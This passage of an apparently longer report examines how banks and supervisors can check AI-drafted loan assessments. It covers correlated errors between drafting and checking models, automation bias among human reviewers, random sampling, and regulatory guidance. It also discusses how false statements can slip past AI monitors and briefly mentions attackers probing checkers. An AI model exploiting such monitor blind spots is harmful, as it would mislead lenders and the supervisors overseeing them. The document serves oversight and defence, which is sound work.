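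In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system answered that its three reference passages did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

When the judges saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, they found 98% as many errors as they did with the full text. A bank could therefore give its checker a few lines of the tax return instead of the whole loan file. But if the drafting model selects those lines, it may leave out the one that contradicts its draft.

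Better evidence doesn't prevent every error, since even the judges with the source scored below 80%. The evidence can also be false. If the owner forges both the accounts and the tax return, the two will match, so it is safer for the bank to get the tax record directly from the tax authority than from the borrower. Some outside data already reaches loan files. Banks use AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores and update the value of property used as collateral, according to Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026).

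A badly informed checker can do harm if the drafting model revises its text in response. In a test of following instructions, Kumar and colleagues' system met 84% of the requirements at first. It met 70% after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and 87% when it was simply told to revise.

### Fixed rules and simpler models

A short program can compare revenue with a tax return and recalculate the growth rate and the ratio of debt to earnings. A fixed rule gives the same result every time on the same data and cannot favour answers that resemble its own. For these reasons, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer treatment decisions, used fixed rules rather than a language model to score nine models.

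Rules catch only the errors that someone anticipated. They can't assess whether the owner's plan for a second shop is realistic, and they raise false alarms when, for example, the accounts and the tax return cover different 12-month periods. The figures must also come from the original records. If the drafting model extracts them, a rule may do correct arithmetic on wrong numbers.

Small models that only decide whether one text follows from another are more flexible than fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from one of these models and gave it the source text. When answers stayed close to the source, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which reword their source, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing. A bank could use such a model to check statements copied from the accounts, but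 it would work poorly on a freely written narrative.

The bank can also use a conventional credit-scoring formula alongside its language models. Suppose the formula uses the bakery's repayment history and account balances to put its chance of default at 8%, while the AI-written assessment implies 2%. A loan officer should find out why the two differ. The formula won't show which statement in the assessment is wrong, and because it leaves out most of the file, its estimate will often differ from a sound assessment's. If the formula takes its revenue figure from the draft, its estimate will also reflect the draft's error.

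A second model is also useful when the first has to be switched off. Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* argues that a fallback model must be running and monitored before an emergency. Having one ready would matter most if many banks had to abandon the same faulty checker at once.

### Another language model

A firm can easily buy a checker from another provider, but this barely reduced false agreement in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. When they compared two models' verdicts using probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. A second provider does make it less likely that one company's outage or unannounced update will affect both models. Informa Connect recommends replacing one model with another to test whether a bank's controls still work.

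A more accurate checker is usually a better purchase, but the bank has to measure accuracy on its own loan files with known answers. A high score on a public test is weak evidence of how accurately the checker will handle files from marketplace shops or from bakeries that sell buildings.

Each added judge makes a panel more expensive, but Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. A panel makes most sense for a bank that has several similarly good judges and no way to tell which is best.

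Asking each question in two opposite forms doubles the number of queries but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It exposes only contradictions, so it would miss the bakery error, which both models make consistently.

### The case for AI monitors despite shared errors

Joe Breeden considers AI monitors the best way to supervise language models in banking. He argues that people lose attention, and that business teams can limit the biases a monitor shares with the model by giving the monitor a precise list of assertions. The monitor can also grade staff, so a bank could compare their failure rate with the language model's.

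Kohli's results give a reason to doubt that precise questions are enough to make checks independent. The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is similar to comparing a message with an assertion, yet their errors were still strongly correlated.

Lists of assertions may well make a checker more accurate without making its errors independent of the drafting model's. A bank could write assertions that are clearer than Kohli's sentence pairs, many of which were ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

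Breeden's design also sends only questionable messages to human reviewers and archives the rest. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but if both models accept a false statement, it goes into the archive without a person checking it.

### What human reviewers add

A person who makes different mistakes from an AI system can be a valuable second check, even if neither is very accurate. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only 8% of the time (20% × 40%).

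Once human reviewers see the AI's verdict, their errors may no longer be independent of the AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A loan officer who has to open the accounts to challenge a "supported" mark faces a similar extra effort.

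Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If the reviewer in the previous example caught only 20% of the AI's errors, the pair would miss 32% of hazards instead of 8%.

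Other studies found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They dropped a correct estimate to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. The pathology figure isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

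*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work. Loan officers may therefore do better than the online workers used in many experiments, but the radiologists were also experts reading a familiar kind of image. Having officers record their own view before they see the checker's marks seems sensible, though it takes time.

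People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the cases, but 30% when they appeared in 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, so training does not remove it. Reviewing loan files is a different task, so the size of the effect could differ, but a more accurate AI system would still leave its reviewers with rarer errors to find.

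In the study closest to checking an AI agent's work, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the automated checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 such hidden faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that an alert on one loan file may not keep an officer careful for long.

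Tian Lu, interviewed in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), ran a field experiment in which loan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm by correcting a small number of its mistakes. When evaluators saw the main factors behind a recommendation, they made better corrections, but not many more of them. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

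*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender whose officers had the final say after an AI recommendation. On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse on complex applications and when they were tired or knew the borrower. The study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any benefit from officers refusing bad loans.

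These results suggest that a loan officer can help most by finding new evidence. An officer who only rereads the draft may miss the bakery's error, but one who phones the owner to ask why income rose would probably hear about the building.

People are less useful for spotting a bias repeated across many decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission research unit, reported that banking and recruitment professionals were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

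### Why checking disagreements is not enough

According to HIIG, a German research institute, credit checks often use a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means rejection and only unclear cases, marked yellow, go to risk analysts. A bank with two models might similarly have its staff check only the statements on which the models disagree.

Suppose the drafting model writes 10,000 statements a month. The checker flags 400 of them, and staff confirm that 300 are wrong. Another 240 (2.5%) of the 9,600 statements that both models accept are wrong, so the checker has caught only 56% of the 540 errors. Staff can't know this from the 400 flagged statements, which would look the same whether the accepted ones contained no errors or 1,000.

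To measure this blind spot, the bank has to draw a random sample from the accepted statements and have people check them. The required sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here p is the expected share of wrong statements, E is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p at 2.5% and E at one percentage point, the sample size n is 3.84 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.0001, or roughly 940. The bank would expect to find 23 or 24 errors and could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 3.5%. At five minutes per statement, the work would take about 78 hours. Halving the margin of error would quadruple that time.

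This rate is a share of accepted statements, while the false-agreement formula gives a share of false statements, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. The sample should also include at most one statement from each loan file, because one misread page can make several statements wrong.

A firm's estimate of its error rate will be too low if the people reviewing the accounts miss errors. If they find only 70% of the errors, a true rate of 2.5% will look like 1.75%. They should therefore work without seeing the checking model's marks and consult outside records, since they could misread the accounts just as the models did.

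The bank can plant statements it knows to be false to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, but this may not make the reviewers more careful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

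The bank can add a targeted search to the random sample. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, 10% of all accepted claims were false, but the rate was 23% among those on which one kind of probe was least certain. Such a search finds more errors per hour, but the bank still needs the random sample to estimate how many errors there are.

### Why a judge cannot replace most human labels

To save labour, a bank could have another language model judge thousands of accepted statements. People would then check a small sample, which the bank would use to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

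The proof first shows that the number of labels can fall by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It then shows that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model, so the factor cannot exceed 2.

The bank's sample shows why high accuracy isn't enough. If 97.5% of accepted statements are correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 97.5% of the time, but its verdicts wouldn't help distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. A judge that flags some statements and has the same accuracy makes as many mistakes as there are incorrect statements in the sample.

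For the bank, the result means that a third model that is at most 97.5% accurate could at best reduce the 940 human checks to about 470. One that made half as many mistakes as the model being checked could at best reduce them to about 235. The original checker can't reduce them at all, because it accepted every statement in the sample.

In practice, when Dorner and colleagues tested judges on general-knowledge questions and chatbot answers, the judges could usually reduce the need for human labels by less than half. The main exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one. Larger reductions are also possible if judging is much easier than the original task. For example, comparing one figure with a tax return is easier than writing a credit assessment, so better evidence can reduce the need for human labels as well as catch more errors.

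### The options for the bakery's loan

The bank's best first step is a cheap rule that compares stated revenue with sales on a tax record, which would catch the building error in every similar file. The credit-scoring formula could then pick out assessments that look too favourable, and an officer could phone those borrowers. The random sample would show how many errors still get through and whether a new checker is worth buying, and changing brands without that measurement would be risky.

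| Check | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost | Would it catch the building error? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checker from another provider | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes both models make | A new contract and new tests | Perhaps |
| More accurate checker | More errors of most kinds | Hard cases that both models misread | A higher price and files with known answers | Perhaps |
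| Panel of models | One judge's unusual mistakes | Mistakes most judges share | A fee for each judge | Perhaps |
| Fixed rules and source records | Wrong figures and sums | Forged records and matters of judgement | Writing rules and handling false alarms | Yes, using the tax return |
| Simpler scoring model | Assessments that look too favourable | Which statement is wrong | Upkeep and many disagreements | Only with independent figures |
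| Questions in opposite forms | Contradictions | Consistent mistakes | Twice as many queries | No |
| Human review | Facts missing from the file | Rare errors and those marked "supported" | Staff time | Probably, if the officer asks why income rose |
| Random sample of accepted statements | The overall rate of shared errors | Most individual errors | About 78 hours for 940 statements | Only if it is in the sample |

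## What supervisors ask for and what they can see

A bank can test its checker on its own loan files, but it can't compare the results with those of 19 competitors. Only a supervisor, a public authority that oversees financial firms, could ask all 20 banks for their results. So far, supervisors' guidance mostly concerns how each firm manages its own AI, and supervisors have little data on whether different firms' systems make the same mistakes.

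### Twenty passes and one shared weakness

Suppose a supervisor sends the 20 banks the same 1,000 false statements about borrowers. A bank may use its checker if the checker accepts no more than 60 of them. Every bank reports that its checker accepted 50, so all 20 pass. These totals don't show whether the checkers accepted the same 50 statements.

| | 20 independent checkers | Five independent vendors, each serving four banks | One shared checker |
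| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements accepted at each bank | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted by at least one bank | about 642 | about 226 | 50 |
| Accepted by ten or more banks | 0 | about 1 | 50 |

To tell the three cases apart, the supervisor has to collect every bank's verdict on every statement.

Real checkers would probably fall between these cases. If two banks' checkers accepted 25 of the same statements, when chance would produce two or three, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.47. The supervisor could calculate this for all 190 pairs of banks without knowing which models they use. But the test would have to include unusual borrowers, such as the marketplace shops, and the supervisor would need to replace the statements regularly so that vendors couldn't train their checkers to reject those particular ones.

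### What authorities know about firms' AI

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) gives the fullest account of what authorities collect. It draws on a survey of FSB members early that year, which received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how widely firms use AI, usually through surveys, and most of these efforts were voluntary. Fewer than half collected data every year and none did so more often, although firms may change models several times in a year.

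Authorities knew much less about the weaknesses that firms share.

| Question | What authorities had in 2025 | What the FSB suggested adding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far do firms depend on outside suppliers? | Survey answers, at many authorities | The number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers |
| How important are those services? | Firms' own ratings, at a few authorities | Registers of critical services and their suppliers |
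| Could firms switch to another supplier? | Little in-depth evaluation | Public comparisons of models' cost and performance |
| Do firms' AI systems act alike? | Firms' rankings of the risk and talks with market contacts, at a few authorities | The number of firms using each common model or data source, and statistical links between AI use and price moves |

For the last question, the FSB could suggest only indirect indicators, because neither direct measures of how AI models interact nor stress-test results were available. It also found little evidence that AI had made market moves more correlated, but this is weak reassurance because so few authorities were looking.

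Outages provide indirect evidence of whether traders depend on the same AI tool. The FSB cites a 2024 paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with interruptions to ChatGPT. An outage takes the same tool away from many traders at once, so a change in trading suggests that some of them depend on it, but doesn't show that the tool leads them to make the same trades.

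The UK has some of the best public data on financial firms' use of outside AI suppliers. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18%. That share doesn't show how much each provider's models mattered to the firms. Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material, and supervisors generally have to rely on such self-assessments.

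Firms do not apply even the basic categories consistently. Some firms that modify a bought model report it as third-party, while others report it as their own, so two banks with the same underlying model could report it differently.

Surveys of banks can also miss overlaps further up the supply chain. Suppose five vendors each supply checkers to four of the 20 banks, so each has 20% of the market. Three of the vendors use the same foundation model, so the checkers at 12 banks depend on it. The other two vendors each use a different model.

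A common way to measure concentration is to square each supplier's share of the market and add up the results. Dividing 1 by that total gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated:

- Vendors: 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5
- Foundation models: 1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = about 2.3

The supervisor would see five suppliers if it asked only the banks. It would have to ask the vendors too, but the FSB found that surveys generally leave out AI suppliers. Even 2.3 could be too high, since models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

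### The Financial Stability Board's advice to firms

The Financial Stability Board's draft of June 2026 sets out 12 practices for firms that use AI. The Board expects more of large firms and of important uses. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden said the draft was likely to influence supervisors even though the practices are voluntary.

The draft lists six common forms of human oversight. They differ in whether a person would see an error that both of the example bank's models missed.

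| Form of oversight | What people do | Would they see the shared error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Yes, but with a "supported" mark next to it |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts that an AI raises | No, because there is no alert |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary, for example when the AI's confidence is low | Only in a periodic review or if a model is unsure |
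| Human-in-command | Decide how much the AI may do and set its limits | Not as part of this role |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or hand its work back to people | Only after someone has noticed a problem |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from customers | Only if the error harms a customer who complains |

Appeals would help a bakery whose loan the bank wrongly refused, but a bakery that gets a loan because its revenue looks higher than it is has no reason to appeal.

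The Board wants human oversight to be more than a formality, so it asks firms to make sure reviewers have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also suggests investigating when people always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. This would help banks find loan officers who rely too much on the checker, although an officer may also approve everything because the drafts are good. The bank would need a sample with known answers to tell the difference.

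The draft holds the firm and its staff accountable even when an AI monitors the agents. This gives each bank a reason to test its own checker, but it doesn't help the bank find out that 19 others have bought the same one.

The draft's most useful advice on shared errors is about benchmarking, where a firm compares its model's output with another model's. The Board considers this most helpful when the other model takes "a different perspective", for example by using different data or methods. This fits the evidence that giving a checker the source documents improves it far more than switching to a checker from another developer. But the advice applies within one firm. If all 20 banks chose the same second model, each bank's checker would have a different perspective from its drafting model, but all the banks would have the same checker.

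The Board takes a similar approach to concentration. It asks each firm to record its own AI suppliers, find out how they manage their supply chains, and prepare to replace them or do the work manually. A bank could do all of this well and still depend on the same model as 11 other banks.

### What changed in the final version

The final version of 15 October calls for closer human oversight of agents in higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. This strengthens the draft, which had already suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for transactions above a certain value.

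Triggers that don't depend on the models' verdicts could catch shared errors. A bank might send an officer every loan above €250,000 and every loan to a type of business it has not lent to before. If both models were confident about the first marketplace shops, the second rule would still have sent them to a person, but a rule that sends only low-confidence cases would not have.

The Board also removed its suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees was also misleading because 20 copies of one agent may all make the same mistake, whereas 20 human reviewers would have different habits.

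According to DIGIT, the Board also added material on documentation, transparency and third-party risks after the consultation. The practices are still voluntary and addressed to individual firms.

### Securities regulators and US bank examiners

IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, wrote its guidance for supervisors rather than firms. Its non-binding toolkit of 25 May gives them practical tools covering every type of AI, including agents, from development to retirement, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). The toolkit also covers monitoring firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers, as A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) reports. This makes it more relevant than the FSB's practices to the problem of a shared checker.

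IOSCO will next review industry practices, including how firms keep records of their AI systems and report on them, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). Better records would make a shared failure easier to investigate.

SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk that replaced SR 11-7 in April, excludes generative and agentic AI, so examiners have no specific standard for judging the example bank's two language models. They can still ask how the bank approves loans and whether those loans are sound, because their powers to examine a bank don't depend on the technology it uses.

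There is a good case for relying on such general powers, because rules written for one kind of AI can quickly go out of date and a bad loan does the same damage whether a person or a model approved it. Authorities that the FSB interviewed in 2025 preferred technology-neutral rules, with AI-specific ones added only if necessary. They also admitted that this approach can make risks specific to AI harder to assess.

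Supervisors won't find a shared weakness through their general powers if 20 teams of examiners each look at one bank and file separate reports. Examiners would need to ask every bank the same questions and combine the answers. SR 26-2 tells each bank to look for common assumptions and data among its own models, and supervisors could do the same across banks.

### Suppliers, exercises and stress tests

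Some authorities can also go directly to the suppliers. The Financial Stability Board notes that authorities in some jurisdictions directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical to finance, and that these suppliers may join banks in incident-response exercises. The EU has such powers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, and the UK has a similar regime. A supervisor could use these powers to ask a supplier which banks use a model, when it last changed and what went wrong.

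These regimes deal mainly with disruption and cyberattacks. The European Systemic Risk Board's warning in July about the most advanced models also concerned cyberattacks. A checker that approves too many loans causes no disruption at first, so its supplier might have no incident to report. If authorities concentrate on the largest technology suppliers, they may also overlook a small company that sells checkers to many banks.

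Exercises could cover this kind of quiet failure. In the UK, a group of public bodies and firms keeps a library of severe but plausible scenarios, and the 2026 edition includes one in which an attacker uses AI to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts. Another exercise could begin with a vendor telling 20 banks that the AI checker it sells them has been too lenient for eight months. The banks would have to find the affected loans and decide whether to keep using the checker, while competing for the same few reviewers.

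Bank stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. If the test relies on the bank's own ratings of its borrowers, it will repeat the checker's mistakes. For example, a bank might have €5 of capital and €100 of loans, including €10 lent to marketplace shops. If its ratings imply that 4% of its loans would default in the recession, and it would recover half of the money on those loans, the estimated loss is €2.

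Now suppose the shops are much riskier than their ratings suggest and 20% of them would default. The loss is then €2.80 (€1.80 on the other loans and €1 on the shops), and the bank keeps €2.20 of capital instead of €3. Supervisors often look for a bank whose results differ from its competitors', but that would not help here because all 20 banks' results would be too good by the same amount.

A supervisor could instead assume that a tenth of the loans approved with the most common checker have the wrong rating, and calculate the losses at every bank together. It would need to know which checker each bank had used for each loan. It would also have to guess the size of the error, since nobody has measured how often checkers miss mistakes in real loan files. The result would show whether the banks could survive such an error, but not how likely the error is.

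### Halting faulty trading across a market

Markets leave much less time to investigate. In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction, and cautioned about the risks from frontier AI.

One proposal would give authorities the power to halt faulty AI trading at many firms at once. A halt could worsen a shortage of buyers, because agents that use the same model may be selling at one firm and buying at another. Suppose traders want to sell €100 million of a share and buy €80 million, which leaves €20 million without a buyer. Agents that use the faulty model account for €30 million of the sales and €50 million of the purchases. If the authority halts only those agents, sellers still offer €70 million but buyers want just €30 million, so the shortfall doubles to €40 million.

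An authority would also have to identify the faulty model within minutes and know which orders came from it. Firms could label their agents' orders, but a label would not reveal whether an AI model had influenced a human trader.

Halting the whole market, as the futures exchange did for five seconds in the flash crash of 2010, avoids both problems. Nobody has to know whether AI caused the fall. But a halt also stops healthy trading, and if the agents are still reading the same false news when the market reopens, they may start selling again.

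A halt would therefore work better if firms could use the time to move their agents to a safer mode. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes kill switches that can hand control back to people gradually. A firm might let its agents close existing positions but not open new ones. But if every firm closed its positions at once, this would itself cause a wave of selling.

Simulations could help authorities choose between such rules before a crisis. The draft suggests that firms test how their agents interact with other agents, and central banks are building a shared simulated market in Project Logos. A realistic test would need the instructions that firms give their agents as well as the models, because two firms can use the same model in very different ways. Firms may be reluctant to reveal their trading strategies, and the results would become more outdated with every model update.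 Simulations are probably better for comparing possible safeguards than for predicting how far prices would fall.

### What it would cost to require different models

Supervisors could also limit how many banks use the same checker, but some banks would then have to use a worse one. Suppose the best checker has a 1% chance of failing on the marketplace shops, and a rule limits each vendor to four of the 20 banks. The other 16 banks then use four less reliable vendors. The table assumes that vendors fail independently and, as before, that damage grows with the square of the number of banks affected.

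| Arrangement | Average number of failures | Chance of ten or more | Average damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 banks use the best checker | 0.2 | 1% | 4 |
| Limit of four banks, other vendors fail 3% of the time | 0.52 | about 0.02% | 2.3 |
| Limit of four banks, other vendors fail 5% of the time | 0.84 | about 0.06% | 3.9 |
| Limit of four banks, other vendors fail 10% of the time | 1.64 | about 0.4% | 8.6 |

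In all three cases, the limit makes a failure at ten or more banks much less likely but increases the average number of failures. It clearly reduces average damage only if the other vendors are nearly as good as the best one. If their failure rate is 5%, the benefit almost disappears, and at 10%, the limit does more harm than good. If damage grew in proportion to the number of failures, the limit would be harmful in all three cases.

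The table also overstates the rule's benefit if all five vendors build on the same foundation model. Banks would then be using weaker checkers for less benefit, so a rule that counted vendors could fail even if every bank obeyed it. A supervisor would do better to measure shared errors with a common test and act only where the overlap is large.

The Board does accept weaker performance for the sake of explainability. If a firm can't explain a model well enough to control its risks, the Board's draft advises it to consider a more explainable one "even if performance is inferior". That choice can protect the firm itself, whereas a bank that uses a worse checker for the sake of diversity shares the benefit with the other 19. Banks therefore have little reason to diversify unless required to. The Board also says in the draft that it does not seek to influence which AI technology firms adopt,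 so a diversity rule would go considerably further.

Requiring different evidence would be cheaper. Supervisors could ask banks to compare the revenue of large borrowers with records obtained directly from a tax authority. Every bank could keep the best checker, and the tax records would provide another chance to catch errors in reading accounts.

### Connecting supervisors to firms' systems

Danielsson and Uthemann have suggested linking authorities' AI systems directly to those of the firms they oversee. A supervisor with such a link could run its common test every night instead of once a year.

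Suppose the supervisor sends 200 false statements a night to the checker at each of the 20 banks, and each checker normally accepts about ten. One morning, the number has risen to 30 at 12 banks and stayed the same at the other eight. The supervisor would have good reason to suspect that a shared model had changed overnight, and it could warn the banks long before any loan defaulted. None of the 12 banks could tell from its own results that other banks had the same problem.

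But the link would create new dangers. The supervisor would hold a list of false statements that get past many banks' checkers, which is what the gang in the earlier example spent €200,000 looking for. An intruder could steal the list or misuse the link itself. Vendors might also learn to recognise the supervisor's questions and handle them more carefully than ordinary loan files.

A warning can also cause problems. If the supervisor tells 12 banks on the same day that their checker is faulty, they may all stop lending to small firms until they have a replacement. It might be safer to ask the banks to send the affected type of loan to human reviewers and keep using the checker for the rest. The supervisor would have to plan this before it found a fault.

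### When supervisors use AI themselves

In June, Bulusu (2026) reported in *IOSCO report highlights increased adoption of AI by regulators* that financial authorities are increasingly using technology, including AI, to analyse the information firms send them. These tools, and the AI judges that some IOSCO members are trying out, could make it practical to compare thousands of verdicts from many banks, but they could also miss the same errors as the banks.

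In the earlier example with 100 hard and 900 easy false statements, the drafting model and the checker both accepted about 24, nearly all of them hard. Suppose the supervisor's model is as good as the bank's checker, so it accepts 5% of the false statements overall but 40% of the hard ones. It will accept about ten of the 24 that got past the bank. A supervisor who expected it to miss 5% would have expected it to accept about one. If the supervisor used the same model as the bank's checker, with the same instructions and documents, that model could accept all 24.

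Agreement between a bank and its supervisor would then give false reassurance at every bank the supervisor reviewed. As with a bank's own checker, the best remedy would be evidence that the banks' models had not received, such as tax records or the same borrower's applications to other banks.

People could also check a sample of accepted statements across banks. Estimating the error rate at a single bank would take 940 checks, but a supervisor that wanted only the average for 20 similar banks could spread those checks over all of them. Each bank would then check 47 statements, which would take about four hours. If 2.5% of statements were wrong, each bank would find about one error, which would look like an isolated slip. The supervisor would see 23 or 24 errors together and might notice that 15 of them concerned shops that sell through an online marketplace.
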